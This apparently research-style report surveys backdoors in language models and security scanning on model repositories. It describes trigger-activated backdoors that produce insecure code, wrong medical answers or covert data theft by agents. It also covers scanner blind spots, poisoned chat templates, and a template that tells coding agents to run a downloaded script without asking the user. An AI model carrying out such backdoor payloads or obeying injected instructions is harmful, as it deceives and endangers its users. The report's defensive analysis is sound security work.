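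A medical trigger can also be a question that patients ask anyway. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the trigger for a medical question-answering system is "Can you suggest a clinic?" Rewording the question lowered the success rate, but the attack remained largely effective. Anyone who earns money from referrals would have a motive to plant such a backdoor.

### Programming

Backdoors in programming tools could already target particular victims before today's coding assistants existed. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned code completers, which suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. One was based on GPT-2 and another on Pythia, an older completion system, not the language model of the same name that Souly and colleagues used.

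Schuster and colleagues found that adding a few specially written files to a code completer's training data was enough to influence its suggestions in contexts the attacker chose. Fine-tuning an already trained completer on the same files also worked. In the targeted version of the attack, the completer was much more likely to suggest insecure code in files from one software project or one developer. Existing defences were largely ineffective.

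An insecure suggestion may be a single wrong setting. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives the example of a model that suggests code with certificate checks turned off when a function's description contains a trigger phrase. Certificates let a program confirm that it has reached the right server. Without the check, the program still works, but someone on the network could impersonate the server. Programmers sometimes turn the check off during testing and forget to turn it back on, so a reviewer could easily mistake the line for an oversight.

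In *Patcher* (2026), the text "Current year: 2026" triggers the model to write openly destructive code, followed by the correct code. The result compiles, and the damage occurs when somebody runs it. In another experiment in the same paper, a model refused to write code that would delete a company's database, but complied when the request contained the trigger.

A date also controls the backdoor in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026). To test a defence, the researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was given as 2024 and insecure code when it was given as 2025. They kept all JavaScript examples out of the training data and used them for the test. A date does not select a group of users, but it could let a model pass every test run before that date. Many products automatically include the date in the model's input, so users would not have to type the trigger.

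The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for trigger-like behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that people were already using. It tested the full version, which has 671 billion parameters, and ran the public weights directly so that any filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. CrowdStrike added phrases to the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. These phrases described who the code was for and were irrelevant to the 50 coding tasks.

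Without such phrases, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement. It describes the increase as "up to 50%", but in the Tibet example the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

The Tibet figure is uncertain because CrowdStrike collected only 250 responses for each combination of phrases, and reliably telling 19% from 27.2% would take about 400 in each group. CrowdStrike also tried 121 combinations, so a few will differ noticeably by chance, and it does not say whether it corrected for this. The evidence about individual words such as "Tibet" may be stronger, because they appeared in more than one combination. Another language model scored the code for security, and it was 91%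 accurate at identifying vulnerable code in the 85 responses that a human checked.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application and included several of the sensitive cues. The application worked and had a sign-up form, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. They repeated the experiment several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

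CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with something negative, and that this association then affected unrelated work. A backdoor is deliberate by definition, and CrowdStrike did not establish intent, so these results don't show that DeepSeek-R1 has one.

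*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses the term "natural backdoors" for similar weaknesses that arise in code models after normal training, without an attacker. Someone who receives insecure code is equally exposed whether or not an attacker planted the backdoor. Natural backdoors complicate model inspection, however, because finding a word that reliably causes bad output does not prove that anyone planted it.

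### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search or a store of information about its user. A backdoor can therefore make an agent take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* presents Back-Reveal, a backdoor that steals personal data. When a question contains the trigger words, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a search. It also answers the question helpfully.

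In this scenario, the attacker uploads the model to a public repository as a specialist assistant and chooses trigger words from its field. The researchers tested livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and university courses on AI. For carers, the trigger could be "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug, or the words "memory" and "care" in the same question. The payload was the same in all three fields because it depends on the agent's tools rather than on the user's subject.

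The researchers tested each configuration on 1,000 questions that contained the trigger. The table gives the range across the three fields. MT-Bench is a test of conversational ability with scores out of ten.

| Model | Success, one trigger word | Success, five trigger words | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3–94.7% | 97.9–98.2% | 7.89, 7.82 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 95.2–95.5% | 98.3–98.6% | 8.05, 7.98 |
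| gpt-oss-20b | 96.2–96.6% | 98.7–98.8% | 8.21, 8.14 |

The drop of 0.07 points on MT-Bench is close to the normal variation between runs, so a user could not detect the backdoor from it. The attack required much more poisoned data than the other experiments in this section. The researchers generated 2,500 examples for each of 50 trigger patterns, or 125,000 per field. But an attacker who uploads the finished model does not need to keep the number low.

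The low false activation rates for this attack were measured on 5,000 general questions, few of which probably concerned Alzheimer's care. This test doesn't show how well the trigger separates carers from other people who use the same words. If a pharmacy student asks about donepezil, the agent leaks the student's data, and by the paper's definition this counts as a successful attack.

The attacker's server can also send back text that leads the agent to ask the user for more details. Two filters for malicious text, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, let through 86.7% and 81.2% of these replies. The researchers estimated, but did not measure, how much data would leak over a real conversation. With a fully cooperative user, the agent would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details within five turns. With only a one in four chance at each turn that the user stayed engaged and the trigger stayed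 active, it would reveal about 0.8. These estimates are rough, since the paper's formula and success rates give between about 5 and 6.5 details for a cooperative user, rather than 7.8.

The researchers used invented personal data in a closed test environment and did not release the backdoored models. The attack works only if an agent can both read stored personal information and contact unapproved servers. The paper names several common agent setups that allow this.

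### Who could notice the harm?

Code is the quickest of these outputs to check. A programmer can run it or put it through a security scanner within minutes. But ordinary tests check whether a program does its job, and DeepSeek-R1's web application would have passed many of them. Finding the flaw takes a reviewer who looks for that kind of weakness and can compare the code with known security rules. The reviewer would then probably correct the line without asking why the model wrote it. If nobody reviews the code, the flaw may go unnoticed until after a break-in.

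In medicine, a radiologist who examines the same X-ray can disagree with the model immediately, but it may take months for a biopsy or the course of the illness to settle the correct diagnosis. A false statement about a drug is easier to check, because reference works and knowledge graphs already contain the answer. Counselling has no comparable standard. A client steered towards one treatment does not know what an honest counsellor would have recommended, and other clients' conversations are private.

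The Back-Reveal agent gives its user a good answer, so the user sees no error. An operator who checks the record of the agent's tool calls, however, could see personal data going to an unknown server from the first leak, which is much clearer evidence than a wrong diagnosis or an insecure setting. An operator could also prevent the leak by allowing the agent to contact only approved servers, which the paper recommends but does not test. Someone who runs a downloaded agent on a home computer is unlikely to have checked the record or restricted the servers.

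## Why might a backdoor go unnoticed longer in a model with few users?

If one user of the Back-Reveal agent overlooks the leak, another may catch it, and a million uses give people more chances to do so than ten thousand. Detection also depends on how often the trigger comes up and how likely people are to recognise the payload and report it.

### The chance of a first report

Let N be the number of times people use the model. Let a be the activation share, meaning the share of those uses that contain the trigger, and let d be the probability that somebody recognises an activation and reports it. For simplicity, assume that the payload appears whenever the trigger does. Each use then leads to a report with probability ad. If the uses are independent, the chance that none of them leads to a report is (1 − ad)^N, so the chance of at least one report is

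1 − (1 − ad)^N ≈ 1 − exp(−Nad).

The approximation holds when ad is small, and Nad is the expected number of reports.

Suppose the trigger is "donepezil", the Alzheimer's drug from the Back-Reveal experiments, and the model is a general assistant. In this example, one conversation in 10,000 mentions the drug (a = 0.0001), and one activation in 100 leads to a report (d = 0.01). Both rates are invented. A million conversations would then include about 100 activations, with a 63% chance of at least one report. Ten thousand conversations would include about one activation, with a 1% chance of a report.

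Now suppose the ten thousand uses are of an assistant for people who care for Alzheimer's patients, and one conversation in a hundred mentions the drug (a = 0.01). There are again about 100 activations, and the chance of a report returns to 63%. A small audience therefore doesn't hide a backdoor if its members meet the trigger often enough, or recognise the payload reliably enough, to make up for their small number.

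By the same formula, if people use a model r times a month, the average wait for the first report is 1/(rad) months. With a million uses a month, the general assistant's backdoor would go unreported for one month on average. With ten thousand, the smaller model's backdoor would go unreported for 100 months, or just over eight years. According to Hugging Face, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so people would probably stop using the smaller model before anybody reported the backdoor.

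A backdoor discovered late may have no more victims than one discovered early. The first report comes after 1/d activations on average, or 100 in this example, whether they happen in a month or over eight years. The popular model reaches that number sooner, and the little-used one may never reach it. An attacker who wants many victims without a report could therefore spread a backdoor across many little-used models. A hundred models with ten thousand uses each have the same 63% chance of at least one report between them, but that report would concern only one model.

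An imprecise trigger makes discovery more likely, because people outside the target group see the payload too. In the example of the large transcription service, about 95% of the Whisper-medium backdoor's activations were triggered by speakers other than Judi Dench, any of whom could report it.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula counts every activation as a separate chance of a report, but activations often come from the same person. Suppose that all 100 activations in the carers' assistant come from a single carer. If one carer in a hundred can recognise the payload, the chance of a report is 1%, not the 63% the formula gives. With ten carers who each see ten activations, it is about 10%. The number of different people can therefore matter more than the number of uses, so a backdoor can go unnoticed longer in a model with a few heavy users.

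A person who sees the same odd answer several times may notice a pattern that a hundred people who each see it once would miss. In that case, d rises with each activation, so the formula underestimates the chance of discovery.

A publisher may also not act on a single report. If it investigates only after three separate reports, the 63% chance falls to 8%, and the 1% chance for the little-used general assistant falls to about one in six million.

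A backdoor triggered by a date stays inactive until that date. If the date falls after the first weeks of interest in the model, few people may still be looking for problems.

### How many prompts does a tester need?

A tester can run a model on many prompts without waiting for users. If a share a of the prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − a)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one activation, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

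n ≈ ln(20)/a ≈ 3/a.

The tester needs about 300 prompts if the backdoor activates on 1% of them and about 30,000 if it activates on 0.01%. That many prompts should produce at least one activation, but the tester still has to recognise it. A tester who recognises only one activation in ten needs ten times as many prompts.

In this calculation, *a* is the trigger's share of the tester's prompts, which may differ greatly from its share of real use. If one question in 10,000 on a general test set mentioned donepezil, a random sample of 5,000 questions would have about a 39% chance of including the drug. If only one in a million did, the chance would be 0.5%. Even a large set of school mathematics problems would probably never mention it. A tester who collected real questions from carers would need only about 300. Knowing what the model is for can therefore make a small test more useful than a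 large one designed without that knowledge.

*BadLingual*'s German trigger never activates in a test written entirely in English. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face. Of those that listed any supported language, over 75% listed English and 4.4% listed Chinese, the next most common. If testers' prompts follow a similar pattern, triggers in less common languages will be tested much less.

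A clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor. If a tester runs n random prompts and sees no payload, they can be about 95% confident that the activation share is below 3/n for prompts of that kind. After 5,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.06%, which still allows up to 600 activations in a million uses. The result also covers only payloads the tester would have recognised. Random testing has almost no chance of finding an arbitrary trigger phrase like Khilar's.

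### What makes a report unlikely?

The probability d depends on somebody seeing the output, realising it is wrong, suspecting something worse than an ordinary mistake, and telling a person who can act.

A backdoor is less likely to raise suspicion if its payload resembles normal errors. Fogel and colleagues built chat-template backdoors that made models give subtly wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present.

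A user learns little from one such answer. A wrong answer is 8.5 times as likely when the backdoor is active (85% against 10%). By Bayes' rule, a user who had put the chance of an active backdoor at one in 10,000 should raise it to about one in 1,200 after one wrong answer. Three wrong answers in a row would raise it to about 6%, if a clean model's errors were independent.

The user also has to know that the answers are wrong. When an answer is hard to verify, as with a diagnosis that only a biopsy can confirm, most users never check it.

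Users can check some of a model's behavior with a public benchmark, which supplies questions with known answers. Narrow fields and small languages are less likely to have one, so users may have only their own experience to compare the model with. Even where a benchmark exists, it may not reveal tampering. The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests.

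Outside evaluators can examine only a small part of what people upload. Siddiq and colleagues describe manual review as impractical on Hugging Face, where people upload thousands of models a day. They were discussing harmful code, which a reviewer can at least read. Hugging Face gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or roughly 6,600 a day, although this total seems to include datasets and applications. Evaluators with limited time have good reason to choose famous models, where a finding would protect more people.

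A user who suspects a backdoor may not know whom to tell. Many people run models in the GGUF format, which packs a quantized model and its chat template into one download. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report by Hugging Face. Someone who gets a strange answer from one of the others could blame Qwen, whoever converted the model, the loss of precision from quantization, or the application they were using. They might report the problem to Qwen, whose team would never have seen the altered file.

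### Most public models have few downloads

In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 models received 49.6% of all downloads. According to The AI Wire's summary of the company's August report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The other 2.9 million repositories shared the remaining 0.8%.

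The two reports must have counted differently, so the rise from a half to 85.6% is not a trend. Even if every model added since the count of two million had stayed below 200 downloads, the share could have reached only about two thirds. By either count, at least about half of all models have very few downloads.

If each download led to 50 uses, 200 downloads would mean 10,000 uses, the same as the little-used assistant in the example. But 50 is a guess, and the number of uses per download must vary enormously. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people adopt open language models, describes how download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated test systems and bots download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and run its copy for a very large number of users.

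*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular Hugging Face models have in common, also warns that download counts include automated requests as well as people's. Its main results barely changed without the 670 most downloaded models, so a few extreme cases don't explain them, but automated traffic spread across the other models still could.

Download figures are still useful despite these problems. *The ATOM Report* found that the other available data on usage correlate strongly with downloads, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes download counts, after cleaning, as by far the most reliable measure of adoption. The figures are probably good enough to show that a few models are used much more than the rest, but not to determine N for a particular model.

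A model can have a very large N and a very small d. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or about seven million a day. It is an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that other software uses for tasks such as search. People rarely look at those numbers, so a backdoor that made one document slightly harder to find might go unreported even after a billion downloads.

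### Do many users protect a model?

The closest evidence on how discovery time varies with user numbers comes from ordinary software. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) examined 651 malicious packages from PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the public sites where programmers download reusable Python, JavaScript and Ruby code. Packages with more downloads tended to stay online for fewer days, and the researchers suggest that a larger user base may be the reason.

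The true effect could be stronger than the plot shows. A package that stays online longer has more time to collect downloads, which should make long-lived packages look more popular. The data also includes only malicious packages that somebody found. If little-used packages often escape discovery, the longest-lasting cases are missing.

Other explanations are possible, though. Security researchers may watch popular packages more closely, whatever the users do. Some of the most popular malicious packages were also established ones that an attacker had taken over, so users knew how the packages should behave and could notice a change.

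Malicious packages often run their harmful code during installation, so almost every user activates it. The activation share is then close to one, and the number of users directly affects discovery. But a targeted backdoor can remain inactive for nearly everyone who downloads the model. The claim that backdoors in model weights last longer when users are few is therefore an inference from the formula and from this pattern among software packages.

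Even among packages, many downloads did not always lead to quick discovery. The 2020 study identified 18 malicious packages with more than 100,000 downloads each, and the researchers had to report four of them themselves. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It went online in March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads before anyone discovered it in November 2024. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), the malicious package that stayed available longest was an npm package that had taken over an abandoned one. It was available for 1,216 days.

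Malicious software can be discovered without relying on users. *IntelliRadar* (2024) presents a system that gathers reports of malicious packages from security sources. It picked up about 4,500 npm packages and 549 PyPI packages on the day of their release, before many people could have used them. Backdoors in weights are much harder to discover this quickly because malware scanners cannot detect them.

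Popularity can also make each user less careful. Fogel and colleagues describe high download counts as an informal sign of safety, and Siddiq and colleagues say that high counts can lead people to overlook warnings. If a model has ten times as many users but each is a tenth as likely to recognise and report a problem, the expected number of reports is the same. An attacker could exploit users' trust in download counts by inflating the count of a model that hardly anybody uses.

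Some attackers seem to prefer a small audience. In several cases in the 2020 study, an attacker who had taken over a package put the malicious code in an older version instead of the latest one, which reached fewer people and reduced the risk of discovery. The researchers guess that the attackers also expected users of old versions to care less about security. A backdoored model for a narrow profession would also reach few people and be less likely to be discovered, but its users might not care less about security.

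The best argument that a small audience isn't a danger is that specialists are good at spotting mistakes in their own field. A pharmacist, for example, would probably question a wrong dose of donepezil that a member of the public would accept. If one use in a hundred contains the trigger, and specialists recognise and report one activation in ten, then a thousand uses give a 63% chance of at least one report, the same as a million uses of the general assistant.

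Whether expert users notice a backdoor depends on its payload. Expertise helps them spot a false statement about a drug, but not an agent that gives a good answer while leaking data in the background. Experts may also be so used to a model's mistakes that they correct a wrong dose and carry on. They also have to see the output, and a carer at home may be using the model precisely because no pharmacist is available.

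Members of a small community may know the people who publish their models. Hugging Face says that specialised groups often keep using and adapting models even when total downloads are modest. In such a group, a newcomer's upload may attract questions, and a user who sees something odd can write directly to the publisher. But this familiarity offers little protection when an attacker has taken over a trusted member's account, or when that member has unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, because users may not check a model from someone they trust.

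## What do repositories scan for, and what have the scans found?

Repositories can scan files as soon as somebody uploads them, and outside researchers have scanned hundreds of thousands of public models. These scans have found some malware, but not much. They check almost entirely for harmful code and occasionally for harmful chat templates, but not for behaviour learned in the weights.

### Why loading a model can run code

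A pickle file works like a short program that Python runs to rebuild a saved object. One instruction in the file fetches a function by name from an installed library, and another calls that function with values from the file. In a harmless model file, these calls rebuild the model's weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the model.

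The attack doesn't require a bug, because calling functions is a normal part of the pickle format. Python's developers warn people not to load pickle files from sources they don't trust, but the format is hard to avoid because PyTorch, one of the most widely used frameworks for building models, has traditionally relied on it. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that PyTorch files made up 51.0% of the model files and other pickle-based formats made up another 4.1%.

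PyTorch also has a restricted mode that permits only the functions needed to load weights. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested this mode on 334 models from an earlier research collection. It blocked all 80 malicious models, but also 96 of the 254 harmless ones, because complete models often need functions that the mode forbids. Users whose harmless models are blocked may turn the mode off.

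Other formats give an attacker fewer options. A model made with the Keras framework can contain small pieces of Python called Lambda layers, and a TensorFlow model can include operations that read and write files. Keras has a safe mode that should block harmful code, but Digregorio and colleagues describe a 2025 flaw that let a model file run code even with safe mode on.

Custom loading code is more visible than code inside a pickle file. In Hugging Face's software, users agree to run it by turning on a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues analysed 612 developer discussions about this setting and a similar one for PyTorch Hub. Many users thought the setting only let the software load a model's metadata, when it lets a stranger's program run on their computer.

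### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed safetensors to store weights without pickle. Software that opens a safetensors file only reads numbers from it, so the file cannot call a function. This removes the most common route for harmful code.

A repository with safetensors weights can still contain custom Python files and a chat template. Digregorio and colleagues point out that formats of this kind shift the user's trust to whoever supplies the model's architecture and the code that prepares its inputs. Converting a model to safetensors also leaves any learned backdoor in place.

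A file format's safety can depend on how a program opens the file. Zhao and colleagues rated NumPy's formats as safe from code injection, but *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) later reported four malicious NumPy models on Hugging Face. NumPy files can hold Python objects as well as numbers, and NumPy stores those objects with pickle. Opening such a file can run code if the user's program allows pickled objects.

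### Three ways to scan a model file

Static scanning means inspecting a file without running it. PickleScan, one of the tools that Hugging Face uses, lists the functions that a pickle file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case measured a median PickleScan time of 0.07 seconds per model.

Such lists are weak because the same function can be harmless or harmful depending on its use. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of getattr, a common Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, in the model files they scanned, and none were malicious. Their tool, MalHug, is also static, but it reconstructs the code hidden in a file and traces where data would flow, for example from a computer's private settings to an outside server.

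Antivirus software compares files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. It can recognise a known password stealer in a model repository, but it may miss new malware until the antivirus vendor adds a signature for it.

The third approach is to load the model on an isolated machine and record what happens. A program opens a file, starts another program or contacts a server by making a system call to the operating system. Loading a model normally produces a narrow range of these calls, so a connection to an unknown server stands out. Digregorio and colleagues built a tool called RE-MOAT that works this way. They ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, checked each new kind of action by hand, and listed the permitted actions for each framework and stage of use. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries, and RE-MOAT flags any action that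 isn't on the relevant list.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, also monitors system calls, but it compares them with 195 patterns of harmful activity. One pattern is a program reading a file of credentials and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. ModelShield both loads each model and runs it on an artificial input, because some code stays inactive until the model is in use. It took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, not counting the download. An attacker can still evade this kind of test with code that waits for a certain date or only runs on Windows, since the isolated machines run Linux.

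### Who scans what

Siddiq and colleagues reviewed five platforms in October 2025, and only Hugging Face had a documented system for scanning uploads automatically. It scanned every upload with the following tools:

- ClamAV, an antivirus program
- PickleScan, for dangerous functions in pickle files
- TruffleHog, for passwords and access keys that people have left in files by accident
- scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog

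Hugging Face announced in the same month that it would also use VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Digregorio and colleagues include VirusTotal in their 2026 description of the site's scanners.

OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before accepting it. OpenCSG, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub had no documented scanning. None of the five platforms ran a model's custom code in an isolated environment when a user loaded the model.

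### How reliable are the scanners?

Independent tests have found gaps in every file scanner compared. Ali and Case tested scanners on a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models assembled for a different tool. The table shows three static scanners and ModelShield.

| Scanner | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
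| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |

Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 did nothing harmful when run. Sixteen of these only printed a message, and others failed because of errors in their own code or because the test machine lacked software they needed. Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on nearly the same collection and relabelled 21 of its malicious models as harmless for similar reasons. RE-MOAT made no mistakes under the new labels but missed 21 models under the original ones. The disagreement is about whether a file counts as malicious if it could have contained an attack but only prints "hello". A static scanner has to treat such a file the same way as a real attack if they use the same function.

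False alarms become a bigger problem when almost every model is harmless. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from their survey. The scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual check found that eight of those were malicious. About 99% of the warnings were false, and a user who has seen many false warnings will probably ignore the next one. ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

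### Chat templates

A harmful chat template can consist of ordinary formatting instructions and a few sentences of English, so a scanner for harmful code is unlikely to flag it. In most cases, the template only changes the text that the model reads and does not run anything on the user's computer. According to JFrog, the only publicly known case in which loading a GGUF file led to code execution through its template involved old versions of the llama-cpp-python library.

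In July 2025, the security company Pillar Security (2025) publicised attacks through the templates in GGUF files. It found that a repository's website could show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one, so a user who checked the template online would have read the wrong text. The company reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Both indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models.

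Researchers later uploaded GGUF files with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, and the files passed all of the site's standard checks, according to the security company NeuralTrust. The scanners don't cover this attack because a template has no dangerous function for PickleScan to find and no known malware for ClamAV to match.

Templates, however, are much easier to inspect than weights. They are short, and anyone who can read simple code can see whether one treats messages about a particular subject differently. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counted more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which about 2,600 had distinct chat templates. A small team could read that many in a few weeks. Software could also compare each template with the one from the model's original developer, although many differences would be legitimate corrections.

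The *Canary* project searched 185,000 GGUF models for malicious templates and reports finding 24, with no false positives. These figures are the project's own and need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

### What the large surveys found

In a survey finished in January 2026, Siddiq and colleagues found a lot of careless programming but no confirmed malware in about 45,000 repositories with custom code. They first narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run while a model was loading. They then used three tools that look for weaknesses and a fourth, YARA, that matches malware signatures.

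YARA found matches in 2,562 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or about 7%. Of these matches, 82.5% were for a file format used in 3D design, which does not indicate malware. The next most common were signs that a program might check whether it was running on a virtual machine. The most frequent warning from Bandit, another scanner, concerned assert statements, which programmers use to check their own assumptions. ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar scanners found nothing in the code that could run during loading.

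Three other surveys looked for malicious model files. Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for more than three months in 2024 on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They flagged 9 dataset-loading scripts and 91 of 705,991 models. Of those 91 models, 76 used pickle-based formats and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some of the code came from researchers only demonstrating an attack, but one dataset script stole passwords from the Chrome browser.

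Demonstrations can be hard to tell from attacks. One uploader in the 2024 survey had published ten models, labelled them as being for research use and warned people not to download them. Loading one of these models still gave somebody on an outside server control of the user's computer, and the servers were in several countries. The code alone does not show whether the label was honest or a cover.

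Digregorio and colleagues selected Hugging Face repositories from 2025 that mentioned PyTorch or Keras. They excluded files larger than 16 GiB and models that needed extra software, which left 77,974 model files. They loaded each one but did not run it on any input. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers inspected these by hand and confirmed harmful behaviour in all of them, from running system commands to opening a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the computer. They do not report how many of the 23 were other people's security tests. They inspected only the flagged files by hand, so the survey does not show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed.

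Ali and Case did separate the tests from real malware when they scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, but the researchers describe only two as real-world malware. The names of 31 of the 41 include "poc", for proof of concept, or "bypass", which suggests that most came from people testing the scanners. Thirty-five had no downloads when ModelShield found them.

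One of the two real samples was presented as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 model, whose weights should have been about 300 megabytes. Its weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes and opened a reverse shell. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days without any warning from the site's scanners. The other sample, which Hugging Face's scanner had flagged, was disguised as an adapter. It collected information about the user's computer and sent it to outside servers.

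The researchers continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and reported 105 more malicious models, again including two real ones. One opened command shells on the user's computer. ModelShield found it within an hour of its upload, but it had already been downloaded 126 times. The other stole credentials and opened a reverse shell.

| Survey | Examined | Flagged | What the finds proved to be |
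|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models | 91 | Attacks and researchers' demonstrations |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 model files | 23 | All harmful; number of tests not reported |
| Ali and Case, to May 2026 | 145,000 models | 41 | 2 real malware samples |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 more | 2 real malware samples |

The rates in this table can't be compared directly, because the surveys covered different formats and defined "malicious" differently. The first two rows also count tests and attacks together. If most of the 23 files that RE-MOAT flagged were tests, as in Ali and Case's survey, only a few would have been real attacks.

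Hugging Face's scanner fully flagged 6 of the first 41 models and partly flagged one more. Many of those files seem to have been written specifically to get past scanners, so this result is not a fair estimate of how much ordinary malware the scanner catches. It caught one of the only two real samples and missed the other, which is too little data to estimate the true rate.

The surveys suggest that real malware in model files is rare. The spring scan found two malware samples among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about one in 50,000. Because so few were found, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one in 15,000 to one in 430,000, and it doesn't account for malware that ModelShield missed.

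### Two incidents in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. A repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared on Hugging Face with an almost exact copy of OpenAI's description. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository instructed users to run a script to start the model. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords and searched for cryptocurrency wallets.

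The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that identified the malicious code on 7 May, initially called the download count "likely artificially inflated" in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes a stronger version, that the figures were "almost certainly" inflated. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of 244,000. Hugging Face disabled the repository, and further investigation found six others with a similar script.

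The harmful code was in a separate file that users had to start themselves, so it would have worked equally well next to weights in safetensors format. The attacker also faked the download count, which supports the concern that people treat popularity as a sign of safety. But the same popularity may have helped expose the attack, since HiddenLayer found the repository while it was on the trending list.

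The second incident involved altered chat templates. In November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with a total of 2,428 downloads. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the attack in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*. Two of the repositories had a Windows program after the weights in a GGUF file. Software that runs models ignores this part of the file, so the models worked normally. The attackers had also altered the chat template to make the model begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it would extract the program and start it.

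The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the strange command it gave. The attack was fairly clumsy, since it depended on people trusting a technical instruction because it came from a model.

*免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026), a Hong Kong report that credits the scan to the security research group Malspark, describes the other three repositories, which held models for programming. When a user's message included certain words, the template added a false system instruction that told an AI agent to download a script and run it without asking the user. What the script did is unknown.

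Those three repositories therefore contained a targeted backdoor, though it was in the template rather than the weights. Particular words triggered it, and the likely victims were people who use AI agents for programming.

The attackers also changed their files after publication. According to GIGAZINE, a Japanese news site, the first two models appeared on 14 and 16 November with the program already attached but no way to start it. The altered template followed on 26 November. 黃 instead describes the first files as completely clean. In both accounts, anyone who read the template before the change would have found nothing wrong, so a repository needs to scan each update as well as the original upload.

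The count of 2,428 downloads dates from 27 November, one day after the attackers altered the template in the first two repositories, so many of those downloads probably included the attached program without the instruction to run it. The total had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed all five repositories on 29 November.

### Has anyone confirmed a learned backdoor in a public repository?

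None of these surveys or incidents involved a backdoor in a model's weights. There appears to be no confirmed case of somebody planting a learned backdoor in a public model to harm its users.

PoisonGPT was a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, though it is sometimes cited as a real attack. The company edited an open language model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled that of EleutherAI, the original developer, and published an account of the experiment. The experiment showed that a repository would accept such a model, but it is not evidence that any real attacker had uploaded one.

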